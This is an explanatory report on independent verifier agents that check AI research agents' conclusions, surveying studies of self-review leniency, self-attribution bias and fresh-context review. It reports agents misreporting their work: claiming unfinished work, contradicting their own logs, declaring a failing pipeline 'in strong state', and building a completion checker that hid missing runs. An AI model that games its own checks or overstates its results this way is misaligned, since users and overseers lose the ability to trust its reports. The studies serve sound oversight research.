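# Independent verifier agents for AI research: reviewing conclusions without seeing the reasoning

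## What a separate verifier does and what it is allowed to see

A research agent is an AI system that carries out an investigation over many steps, searching for sources, writing and running code, reading the results, deciding what to do next, and writing up its conclusions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, counts a system as an autonomous research agent if it picks the next action within at least one stage of the research, rather than having a person steer every step. One way to check an agent's conclusions is to give them to a second agent, the verifier, which does not see the notes and deliberation that led to them. The idea comes from human practice. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compares it to code review by someone who did not write the code and to peer review by scientists who did not run the experiment.

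### What a research agent leaves behind

Claude Science, a tool Anthropic built on its model Claude, is a typical research agent. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science* page, the user describes an analysis in plain language, and Claude writes and runs the code, pulls data from scientific databases and saves the results as versioned files. Each file is saved with the conversation around it, a script that reproduces it, a log of every command that ran, and a list of the installed software with version numbers. When the script and the log differ, Anthropic tells users to trust the log.

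The material a verifier could be shown falls into three categories, which are the report, the record and the working reasoning. The report is the finished write-up, including any argument the agent makes in it. The record holds the plan the user and the agent agreed on, the data, the code that ran, the logs and the result files. The working reasoning is the agent's private notes, plans and deliberation. A trajectory is the full history of a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in the trajectory and distinguishes it from the outcome. For example, an agent can end its trajectory by announcing that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

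This invented case is based on an example in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026), in which 20 of 24 planned jobs succeed. An agent gets approval for 24 training runs on one dataset, with 12 for a new method and 12 for the baseline, the older method it has to beat. Four runs of the new method crash. The agent averages only the eight that finished and reports 74.0 for the new method against 71.9 for the baseline, a gain of 2.1 points. It adds that the gain holds "across datasets". The report names the single dataset but doesn't give the number of runs behind either average.

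We don't know what the four missing runs would have scored, but if they had finished with an average of 67.7, the new method's mean over all 12 runs would have been 71.9 and the gain would have been zero.

In this case the report consists of two averages, a gain and a claim about scope. The record contains the plan for 24 runs, the log with four crashes, and a file of 20 scores. The working reasoning might include the agent's note attributing the crashes to a memory fault on the machine rather than to the method. The note may well be right, but a verifier that reads it first may never investigate the crashes.

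### Starting from a fresh context

A language model works from a context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* page defines as all the text the model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. The page compares the window to working memory, as distinct from what the model learned in training. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a window of one million tokens, which are pieces of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. According to Anthropic's *Best practices* for its coding agent, the window fills up during a session with every message, every file the agent reads and the output of every command. So if a user ends an investigation by asking the agent to check its work, the window already contains the agent's earlier decisions and its reasons for them.

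A fresh context is a new model session that contains none of the conversation that produced the artifact under review. Song discards that conversation, opens a new session with only the final artifact and a standard review prompt, and uses the findings to revise the artifact. Song puts the artifact at 5,000 tokens or fewer, while the session that produced it often exceeds 50,000.

A new session may still run the same model as the author. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) notes that reviewing in a separate context separates the roles, but the reviewer may share the author's training biases or read the same misleading documentation.

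A new session may also have access to information from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Core concepts* page for Claude Science describes a memory feature that carries saved facts from one session to the next. It also notes that code in one session can read the stored tool results of all the user's sessions, which sometimes include copies of earlier messages. Anyone using a second session there as a home-made verifier would have to turn memory off and keep the verifier from reading those files. Otherwise, the verifier could see the withheld reasoning.

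### Forming a view before reading the reasoning

The verifier forms its own view before it reads the research agent's reasoning. It can still open the agent's notes afterward, for instance to find out where the two diverged.

Most verifiers of this kind read the report, so they have its conclusion and printed argument from the start. A stricter design hides those too. *VADE* (2026), a system that builds analytical tasks for agents from professional sources, includes a reproduction step in which a model receives an objective, a set of verified evidence fragments and a list of required outputs. The prompt deliberately leaves out the reference analysis, its derivation and all earlier attempts, so the model has no existing answer to follow.

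Many designs fall somewhere in between. *Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a physics system in which a verifier for single steps receives one entry from the solution's ledger, the entries it depends on, "and nothing else". The verifier restates the claim in its own terms, then tries to derive it by another route. The entry may itself be a derivation. In mathematics the argument is what is under review, so the verifier can be shown the proof even when the working reasoning is withheld.

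In self-review, by contrast, the agent that did the work also checks it, usually in the same session. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, describes self-review as fast and low in overhead but blind to its own mistakes. Teaching slides from UT Austin attribute the problem to the builder's explanation still being in the context, where "agreement is the easy continuation". Agents tend to be lenient with their own work, though it takes experiments to determine how lenient.

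Scoring against a rubric is different again, even when a separate model does it. *VeriGraph* (2026), a system for data-analysis agents, prompts a model to act as a senior data scientist and grade a set of findings for relevance, soundness and analytical value. The grader decides whether the conclusions are plausible and whether standard practice supports them, but it never has to work out the answer itself. The 2.1-point gain in the invented case could score well because it is relevant and plausible and follows from the two averages.

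Scores also give readers little to inspect. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the scores that an existing method gave to 180 agent runs, all from tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed. Of these scores, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, and none came with an account of what the scorer had checked. In this report, a verifier returns findings with evidence for each, and may also return a score.

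Finally, in a debate, agents read and answer one another's arguments. *Adversarial Review* describes a mild version for code, in which a reviewer evaluates the code, a critic audits the review, and the two work through their disagreements in a structured exchange. This may well improve the review, but an agent that has read the other's argument can no longer give a view independent of it. Song also treats debate as a different setting from reviewing an artifact.

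### What to hand over

Withholding the working reasoning still leaves the question of how much else the verifier should see. Song's main condition shows it only the artifact, and a variant adds the prompt that produced the artifact. The external AI reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) likewise judged papers written by agents, as journal referees would.

According to Anthropic's *The reviewer* page, Claude Science's built-in reviewer rereads Claude's recent responses, the approved plan, the saved files and the execution record, and checks whether the claims match what ran. The page does not list private reasoning among these inputs. The reviewer does not rerun the analyses or judge whether the method was right for the question.

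The verifiers in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) grade whole trajectories of a personal-assistant agent, with a median of 53 events and 20 tool calls per run. Some of the criteria cover how the agent worked, such as whether it performed the steps in order, which is hard to judge from a finished answer.

| What the verifier receives | What it has in front of it in the 24-run case | Where this arrangement occurs |
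|---|---|---|
| Report only | The two averages, the 2.1-point gain and the words "across datasets" | Song, main condition |
| Report and task | The same, plus the user's request to compare the two methods | Song, variant with the original prompt |
| Report and record | The same, plus the plan for 24 runs, the log of four crashes and the 20 scores | Anthropic's reviewer in Claude Science |
| Full trajectory | The same, usually with the agent's note on why the crashes did not matter | *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* |

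Much of the dispute over independent review comes from failing to distinguish the record from the agent's working reasoning. If a verifier that sees only the report misses the four crashed runs, that is evidence for giving it the log, since some faults can't be seen in a report at all. It isn't evidence for or against showing the verifier the agent's reasoning. If a verifier that sees the full trajectory catches the crashed runs, either the log or the reasoning may have revealed them, and the result alone is not enough to determine which.

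Waks and Glocker decide which evidence to trust by whether the agent can write to it. They distrust its transcript, its narrative and its claim to have finished. They protect the approved plan from the agent's edits, and they assume that the agent cannot alter the record of what ran. If it can, the log is no more reliable than the agent's narrative. Sun and colleagues apply a similar rule inside their verifier, where software generates one claim about what happened for each recorded tool call, based on the recorded result rather than the agent's summary.

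Jarmak retells an anecdote that shows how a fresh start can go wrong without such a boundary. A resumed coding agent inherited a nearly complete checklist and a clean working directory from an earlier attempt that had changed nothing. The new agent ticked off the remaining steps, also changed nothing, and declared the task complete. The checklist contained only the earlier agent's account of its progress.

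In practice, an agent's work can never be perfectly separated from its reasoning, because code has comments and plans have rationales. If the agent in the invented case had written "skip failed runs, hardware issue" above the line that drops them, any verifier that reads the code would see part of the agent's reasoning.

Outside verifiers often have no record of the run to check. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. Without them, a verifier could read the report and the code but would not know what happened when the code ran.

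### Measuring a verifier

Recall is the share of real errors that a verifier flags. The invented report has two errors, the dropped runs and the inflated scope, so a verifier that flags only the inflated scope has a recall of 50%.

Precision is the share of the verifier's flags that are real errors. If it raises four flags and only one is a real error, its precision is 25%. Precision matters because, as Anthropic warns in its advice on coding agents, a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

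F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This verifier's F1, the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, is 33%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a verifier can't score well by flagging every sentence when few are wrong. If one sentence in twenty of a report were wrong, a verifier that flagged every sentence would have 100% recall and 5% precision. The ordinary average of those figures is 52.5%, but F1 is under 10%.

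Measured accuracy can be low. Song planted five errors in each of 30 artifacts, and the fresh-session reviews returned an average of 4.5 findings per artifact, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. Precision was 31.5%, recall 27.1% and F1 28.6%. (Song averaged each measure across artifacts, so F1 differs slightly from the value calculated from the average precision and recall.) The precision figure may be somewhat low because a finding that matched no planted error counted as false even if it identified a genuine mistake.

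A false rejection is a verdict that correct work is wrong. For example, a verdict of "unsupported" would have been a false rejection if the agent had accounted for all 24 runs and claimed a gain on only one dataset. A groundless flag is different, because a verifier can raise several and still accept the conclusion.

The harm from a false rejection depends on what happens next. In the olympiad-mathematics system of *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), accepting a bad proof ends the search for a good one, but rejecting a good proof only causes delay, because the proof stays in the pool of candidates. The system therefore accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments are favorable. Relaxing that to 14 of 16 raised the share of incorrect proofs it accepted from about 1% to 17%, and the looser rule let in one incorrect proof for each correct proof it recovered.

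## Why an agent is a poor judge of its own conclusions

The case for a separate verifier has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that judges work inside the session that produced it is too lenient.
2. The leniency comes from that context, and not only from a lack of ability.
3. A verifier can check the conclusions without that context.
4. So a separate verifier that doesn't see the reasoning should find more errors.

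The argument fails if any of its three premises is false. If agents judged their own work accurately, there would be nothing to fix. If they misjudged it only because they couldn't tell good work from bad, the same model would misjudge it in a new session too. If an error showed up only in the agent's private notes, a verifier without them would miss it. Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is still a prediction, because a verifier that avoids the agent's leniency also lacks what the agent learned during the work.

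### How agents rate their own research

Anthropic warns in an engineering post on long-running agents that agents tend to praise their own work confidently, even when a person would call it mediocre. The problem is worst in subjective tasks such as design, where no software test can show that the agent is wrong.

Agents can be just as confident in research, where measurements could show that they are wrong. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of agents on AI research tasks, describes a run in which the agent had to improve replay buffers, the stores of past experience from which a learning system trains. The agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average return, the score it was trying to raise, was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. It made such statements after changing code or launching a job, without testing whether the change had worked. When results were poor,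 agents blamed the settings or the training time and didn't question the approach.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, looked for such behavior on a larger scale. They asked nine agents to write follow-up papers on 15 open problems that scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, had proposed from their own work. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check of whether their claims matched their code and logs. The text and the code disagreed in 90 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed. Many papers had several of these faults. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, but it also served as the judge, so its own score warrants caution. The other eight agents passed on 10 of 120.

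The agents had ample chance to catch these faults. They had no time limit, and whenever one stopped, the researchers relaunched it to assess its own submission and continue if it found the work incomplete, for up to five rounds. Lee and colleagues read 64 randomly chosen runs and found lenient self-checking in 58. The agents treated a narrow check as proof that they had met a broad requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34 runs, some of which also showed lenient self-checking, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or carried on instead of fixing it, so a verifier that pointed out the shortfall would have told it nothing new.

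In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernel functions at two settings of a parameter, 6 and 7. The program it wrote to launch the experiments listed these families only at setting 7. The agent then wrote a completion checker and copied the list of expected runs from the launcher instead of from the plan. Every run on that list had finished, so the checker reported "41/41" with no missing outputs, even though the agent had never scheduled the four runs at setting 6. The agent kept trusting the checker in its later reviews.

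The count was accurate, but it compared the finished runs with the launched ones, when the question was whether the agent had launched everything it planned. A much stricter reviewer would also have got 41/41 from that script. The log wouldn't have helped much either, because it shows 41 successful runs and no crashes, unlike the log in the invented 24-run case, which records four. To find the gap, a reviewer has to compare the list of runs with the original plan. A separate verifier could do that if it has the plan and doesn't reuse the agent's checker.

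Lee and colleagues did not give the same papers to reviewers in fresh sessions, so their study shows that the agents' checks were too weak but not why. The cause may be the feedback agents get rather than the session they work in. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), agents carried out tasks in business software and almost always reported success, whether the result was optimal, poor or wrong. The paper attributes this to uneven feedback. Faulty code raises an error message at once, but the software gives no warning when an agent breaks a company policy, and training on code may teach a model to treat a program that runs as a completed task. If that is the cause, a verifier with no better feedback could be just as likely to accept poor or wrong results.

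### The same patch in a different place

To test whether the session itself causes leniency, researchers have to keep the work the same and change only where the judge encounters it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. A chat model reads its context as a conversation in which each turn belongs to either the user or the model, so the same text can appear as something the user supplied or something the model wrote earlier.

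In the code-correctness setting, a model wrote a patch, a set of changes to a program, for a real software issue. The project's own tests determined whether the patch worked. The model rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale in one of three arrangements:

- **New context:** the patch arrives in the user's message, as a proposal with no named author.
- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and rates it within a single reply.
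- **Later turn:** the patch stands in the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

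When GPT-5 rated patches it had written itself, AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. This means that if one passing and one failing patch were compared, GPT-5 rated the failing one higher about 1 time in 100 in a new context and about 11 times in 100 in the same turn. Most of the drop came from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of passing patches.

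When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same-turn and later-turn formats, AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the formats alone do not make every judge worse. The bias was strongest when a model judged what it had actually generated. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on somebody else's code will therefore overestimate how well it reviews its own code.

Telling the model that it wrote the work had little effect. When the patch was in a new context, the average rating typically changed by no more than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Removing the author's name will therefore probably do little to improve a verifier, and moving the work out of the session will probably do more. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help either. The bias persisted when Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could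 reason before rating the harmfulness of code.

This is the best evidence that context causes leniency, but it concerns where the work appears in the conversation, not the agent's working reasoning. The experiment removed the reasoning that preceded the patch, and reasoning models still showed the bias. The result therefore supports starting a new session, but it doesn't settle whether the verifier should read the agent's notes. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that reasoning text can sway a judge against the evidence, which is some reason to withhold it too.

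Khullar and colleagues also point out that their tasks were simple and short. A research agent may work through hundreds of steps before it judges a conclusion, and its software may compress the early part of the session to save space. The bias could be stronger or weaker under those conditions.

### Errors a model corrects only when they are someone else's

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error in either the model's own reply or the user's message. For example, if the question is what 1 + 1 equals and Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply, the model ends its turn without correcting the error. If the same sentence is in the user's message, the model objects and answers 2.

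Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open-source models without reasoning training, on problems ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics.

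These models did have the knowledge to correct the planted error. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after it, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to the models' training examples, which almost never show anyone making a mistake and then fixing it. Training one small model further on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Two of Tsui's other results limit how far this finding applies to research agents. Models trained to reason at length have little or no blind spot, and in some tests they corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. Research agents now commonly run such models, and all nine in *Into the Unknown* ran at maximum reasoning effort. Khullar and colleagues found bias in reasoning models, but this is compatible with Tsui's results because their models judged finished work, whereas Tsui's could fix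 an error while still answering.

Planted errors also exaggerate how much it helps to present a model's error as coming from outside. Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, then presented them this way. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. They knew enough to catch at least that share, and the rest may include errors beyond their ability. Song compares review in the same session with review in a fresh one, and cites the blind spot as a reason to expect fresh review to do better, but doesn't measure the blind spot directly.

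Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how strongly models stick to their first answers. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice or none, and then gave a final answer with its first choice either visible or hidden. The small Google model Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first choice was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the choice was visible and there was no advice, it never changed its answer. Sticking to the first choice wasn't always a mistake, since that choice was right about three-quarters of the time. But seeing it also raised the model's confidence, even though it added no information about the city.

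The effect vanished when Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from another model. This seems to conflict with the finding that stated authorship hardly matters. A label may be able to remove a model's impression, created by the conversation, that an answer is its own, but not create that impression by itself. Neither study tests this explanation, and the two used different models and tasks.

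### Leniency that survives a new session

Context doesn't fully explain the problem, because the same model often judges poorly even in a fresh session, as Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They gave agents 100 difficult software tasks, then asked a separate agent running the same model for the probability that each patch was correct. It saw the task, the patch and the modified code, but not the history of the work, and could not run the tests.

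| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The AUROC figures are barely better than guessing, while Khullar and colleagues measured 0.99 in a new context. The studies used different tasks and models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a fresh session may not be enough. It can help when the original session would impair a judge that can otherwise tell good work from bad, but on these harder tasks the judges had little of that ability to begin with.

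GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both overestimated how often patches would succeed, whichever model wrote them, so favoritism toward a model's own patches doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates were 23 points higher for its own patches than for those from another model family, while Gemini's were 19 points higher for GPT's patches than for its own.

*Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) asked 11 models to convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3. Such a conversion can silently change a program's results. For example, 5 / 2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3. In a separate call, each model judged whether its converted program still behaved like the original, without being told whose work it was. The models approved 83 of 262 faulty conversions (31.7%).

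The models varied widely around this average. Several approved none of their faulty conversions, which doesn't prove good judgment, because a model that rejected everything would do the same. One approved all of its faulty conversions, sometimes through a bad inference that a new session can't fix. It correctly stated that the two versions of Python divide differently, then concluded that the program's behavior was unchanged because the program still used the same division sign.

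A model may favor its own errors even when it isn't told that they are its own. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how permissive each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the researchers found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own. For example, if a model accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean that it accepted about 78% of its own.

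The likely reason is that the model makes the same mistake twice. When it answered the question again without seeing the wrong answer, it repeated that answer or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases. These are small models working on images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier research agents. But an error that comes from a model's training will be present in every session that runs the model.

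Context causes some, but not all, of an agent's leniency toward its own conclusions. Moving the work out of the session removes this source of error, and its share of the total error depends on the model and the difficulty of the task.

### What the agent knows about its own work

Critics of separate review can reply that the agent's context also gives it useful knowledge, such as which approaches it tried and abandoned, why it chose a setting and what an oddly named file contains. In the 24-run case, the agent's note about a memory fault might help a reviewer distinguish bad luck from a method that crashes on difficult data.

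Self-review can also lead to real changes in the work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), research agents score their own ideas, experiments and papers, and revise anything that falls below a threshold. For the agent Claude Code, revision raised the average score by 2.1 points for ideas and 2.2 for experiments. It did not raise the average for papers, and 23% of paper revisions lowered the score. Because the agent scored its own revisions, part of the rise may reflect leniency toward the revised version. Agents did not always favor their own work, though. Kimi Code, the most generous reviewer of the three agents compared, gave its own papers an average of 5.0 and Claude Code's papers 6.2.

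How much self-review helps seems to depend on how much the model has already checked. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) gave Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the same instruction to review their own drafts and found opposite results. The paper suggests that one of them checks more while it writes, so a second look has less to add and may break something that worked.

Some models are too harsh on themselves. Khullar and colleagues had ten models rate the harmfulness of essays they had not written. Seven rated the essays as more harmful, by as much as 2.4 points out of ten, when the conversation presented the essays as their own. Kaddour and colleagues showed an agent the history of an unfinished run. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5 put the chance of success at 17% on average, below the true 27%. Its doubt was not a useful warning of failure, because its confidence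 fell over the course of a run by an average of 46 points when the run later succeeded and by only 38 points when it failed. Excessive doubt leads to unnecessary rewrites wherever a rejection triggers a rewrite, as in the pipelines that *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) studies.

The objection is a good reason to let an agent review and improve its work before anyone else sees it, but a weaker reason to accept the agent's approval as evidence that the conclusion is right, because errors in self-review occur in both directions and vary from model to model.

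### What evidence the rest of the argument needs

The idea that a verifier can check conclusions without the agent's context is most plausible for code, because a patch and the program around it contain nearly everything that determines whether the patch works. A research conclusion also depends on which runs the agent launched, which it dropped and what it had agreed to do. To test the idea, researchers need known errors of several kinds and verifiers given different materials. They can then see which errors verifiers miss when they have only the report, and which they still miss when they also have the record of the agent's work.

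To test whether a separate verifier finds more errors, the same model should review the same work with the same instructions and budget, once with the working reasoning and once without it. Reviewing twice in the original session would be a useful control, since any second look may find more errors. The test should include natural errors as well as planted ones, because Tsui's results for the two differ greatly.

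The comparison also has to count false alarms, because a verifier can find more errors just by being harsher. Kaddour and colleagues saw this when they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a patch would pass. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its average estimate by 12 points on failing patches and 11 points on passing ones. Its estimates came closer to the true success rate, but it was no better at telling which patches would fail. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 16 points on failing patches and 8 on passing ones. A better verifier should show this kind of gap, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

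## Experiments that withhold the reasoning

A user who opens a new session and asks for a review may change three things at once. The work no longer appears among the model's own earlier replies, the reviewer may be a different model, and the reviewer may no longer see the reasoning behind the work. Each change is possible without the others. For example, if a user pastes the agent's notes into a new session, the session changes but the reviewer can still see the reasoning.

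Designers of research systems often give the verifier a fresh context and withhold the producer's reasoning at the same time. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a verifier that starts in a fresh context and "does not inherit the producer's reasoning trajectory". The verifier gets the hypothesis, the plan, the experimental artifacts and the evaluation criteria. The stated aim is to weaken the influence of earlier decisions. If such a verifier finds more errors than self-review would, either the fresh context or the missing reasoning could be the cause.

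Some experiments help separate the effects of a fresh session, a different model and withheld reasoning. *Cross-Context Review* (Song) compared review in the original session with review in a fresh one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared models by giving the same material to reviewers from other developers. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed a verifier either an agent's code changes or its whole trajectory. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) had models judge answers with and without the reasoning behind them.

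| Comparison | Changes the session | Changes the model | Changes access to the reasoning | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song: fresh review against self-review | Yes | No | Yes | Access to the user's request |
| Song: fresh review with the request against one without it | No | No | No | Access to the request, wording of the prompt |
| Song's follow-up: another model against the same model | No | Yes | No | The reviewer's ability and built-in instructions |
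| Zhang and colleagues: code changes against trajectory | No | No | Yes | Access to the log of actions |
| Tu and colleagues: answer against answer with reasoning | No | No | Yes | None of note |

### Cross-Context Review

The 30 artifacts in Song's experiment were ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Korean. The model also planted the 150 errors, five in each artifact: a false fact, a contradiction, a problem with the intended environment, a passage that readers could misunderstand and an omission. In a business-day calculator, for example, one error counted Saturdays as working days.

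Opus 4.6 reviewed each artifact in four ways, with three runs of each.

| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artifact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One self-review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The user's prompt and the artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

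The fresh session that saw only the artifact had the highest F1, but it beat a single self-review by just 1.5 points and found slightly fewer of the planted errors. Its lead came from higher precision, with 3.1 unmatched findings per artifact against 4.2 for the self-review.

Recall was low in every condition. The reviewers caught at most half of the factual errors and at most 18% of the problems with the intended environment. The scoring may explain part of this. Song's program matched findings to planted errors by line number and shared keywords. The keywords came from Korean descriptions, but the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English.

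Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, used the same artifacts but asked for reviews in Korean and adapted the matching program to Korean grammar. Recall for one fresh review was then 52.9%, so it still missed almost half of the planted errors. Song attributes the better scores to the new program, but these reviewers also returned about twice as many findings (9.3 per artifact against 4.5), which the change of program can't have caused.

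### What the revision left standing

The first version of *Cross-Context Review*, from March 2026, reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later withdrew most of that claim. The original tests used only the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and a single self-review scored 25.7%. In the second run, the self-review scored higher, with 28.6% against 25.0% for the fresh session. In the third, the fresh session scored 26.9% with the request and 23.7% without it.

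Song also excluded one self-review run because 92% of its descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The files contained transcribed findings without the model's raw output, so Song couldn't confirm that this run's findings came from a review. The other runs in this experiment also lack raw output, so their records are unverified, though Song found no similar sign of trouble in them.

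A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The fresh session's lead over one self-review is significant only if the doubtful run is included, with a p-value of 0.043 with the run and 0.26 without it. The lead over the fresh session with the request narrowly misses significance, at 0.057. Only the lead over a second self-review remains clearly significant, at 0.004.

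That surviving result is weak evidence for using a new session, because a second review can make results worse even without the old conversation. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song added a second, independent review in another fresh session and pooled the findings. F1 fell from 37.6% to 26.3%. False flags rose from 5.2 to 9.7 per artifact, while planted errors found rose only from 2.6 to 3.1.

The wording of the request may have made the second self-review look even worse. The prompts in Song's follow-up instruct the model to check again and focus on parts it had not pointed out before, so a model that complies will leave out errors it has already reported. This would lower the score if only the second list was counted. The results suggest it was, since second self-reviews matched 1.1 planted errors per artifact, against 1.4 for single self-reviews. This explanation remains a guess because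 Song did not record the exact prompts these sessions received.

The experiments also give little reason to hide the user's request. When Song withheld it from models by other developers, F1 rose by 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song did not test whether these differences were significant. In research, hiding what the user and the agent agreed on would keep the verifier from catching some errors. In the 24-run case, a verifier that doesn't know the plan can't tell that 20 results are too few.

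### Code changes or the whole trajectory

Zhang and colleagues kept the verifier's model and session the same and varied what it could read. Seven coding models worked on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, where agents use a command line for jobs such as configuring a server, and SWE-bench Verified, where they fix real problems in open-source software. One model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviewed all the work in a fresh context. It could run its own tests in the agent's workspace but was told not to change the agent's files. If it objected, the agent received its findings and had one chance to revise.

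The verifier always saw the task and the agent's changes to the files. In half of the designs it also saw the trajectory, which according to the paper's appendix contained "the agent's reasoning, messages, and actions". Withholding the trajectory therefore hid the log of the agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

The table shows the average gain over the same agents without added verification. For the coding benchmarks, the gain is the rise in the percentage of tasks solved. For 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game, people compared the reviewed and unreviewed versions without knowing which was which. The gain there is the percentage of comparisons the reviewed version won minus the percentage it lost.

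| Tasks and style of review | Changes only | Full trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, claim-guided | +5.9 | +8.4 |
| Terminal-Bench, task-first | +6.9 | +9.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, claim-guided | +5.1 | +6.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, task-first | +6.6 | +3.9 |
| Visual tasks, claim-guided | +21.2 | +13.2 |
| Visual tasks, claim-guided, with required visual inspection | +23.8 | +21.6 |

The trajectory helped on Terminal-Bench. However, the difference in improvement between the two claim-guided designs overstates the benefit, because the one without the trajectory started from a baseline of 56.8% and the other designs from 55.1%. The two claim-guided designs had final accuracies of 62.7% and 63.5%. The benefit may come from the log of actions, since a server task can change running services and system settings that a list of file changes doesn't show.

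Results were mixed on SWE-bench Verified, where the product is almost entirely file changes. Under task-first review, six of the seven coding models gained less when the verifier had the trajectory, but with so few tasks, average gaps of one to three points could be due to chance.

On the visual tasks, the verifier did better without the trajectory, by 8.0 points when it could choose whether to look at the finished product and by 2.2 when it had to look. Perhaps a verifier that has read the agent's account of a web page is less likely to open the page, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. They recommend giving the verifier the task and the changes by default, partly because the trajectory raised the verifier's cost by 29% to 43% on the coding benchmarks.

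### Task-first and claim-guided review

The two styles in the table differ in how the verifier decides what to check. In task-first review, the verifier starts by listing the task's requirements and giving each a weight from 1 to 3. It then looks for places where a seemingly correct solution could be wrong. Finally, it runs the finished product and compares the result with an answer it worked out independently.

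Claim-guided review starts with a critical reading of the agent's work. The verifier still lists the requirements, but it also asks what each change assumes and what it could break. It notes every place where the agent declares success, skips a check or settles an ambiguity by picking an interpretation. The verifier treats each of these as a hypothesis and tries to disprove it by running the product.

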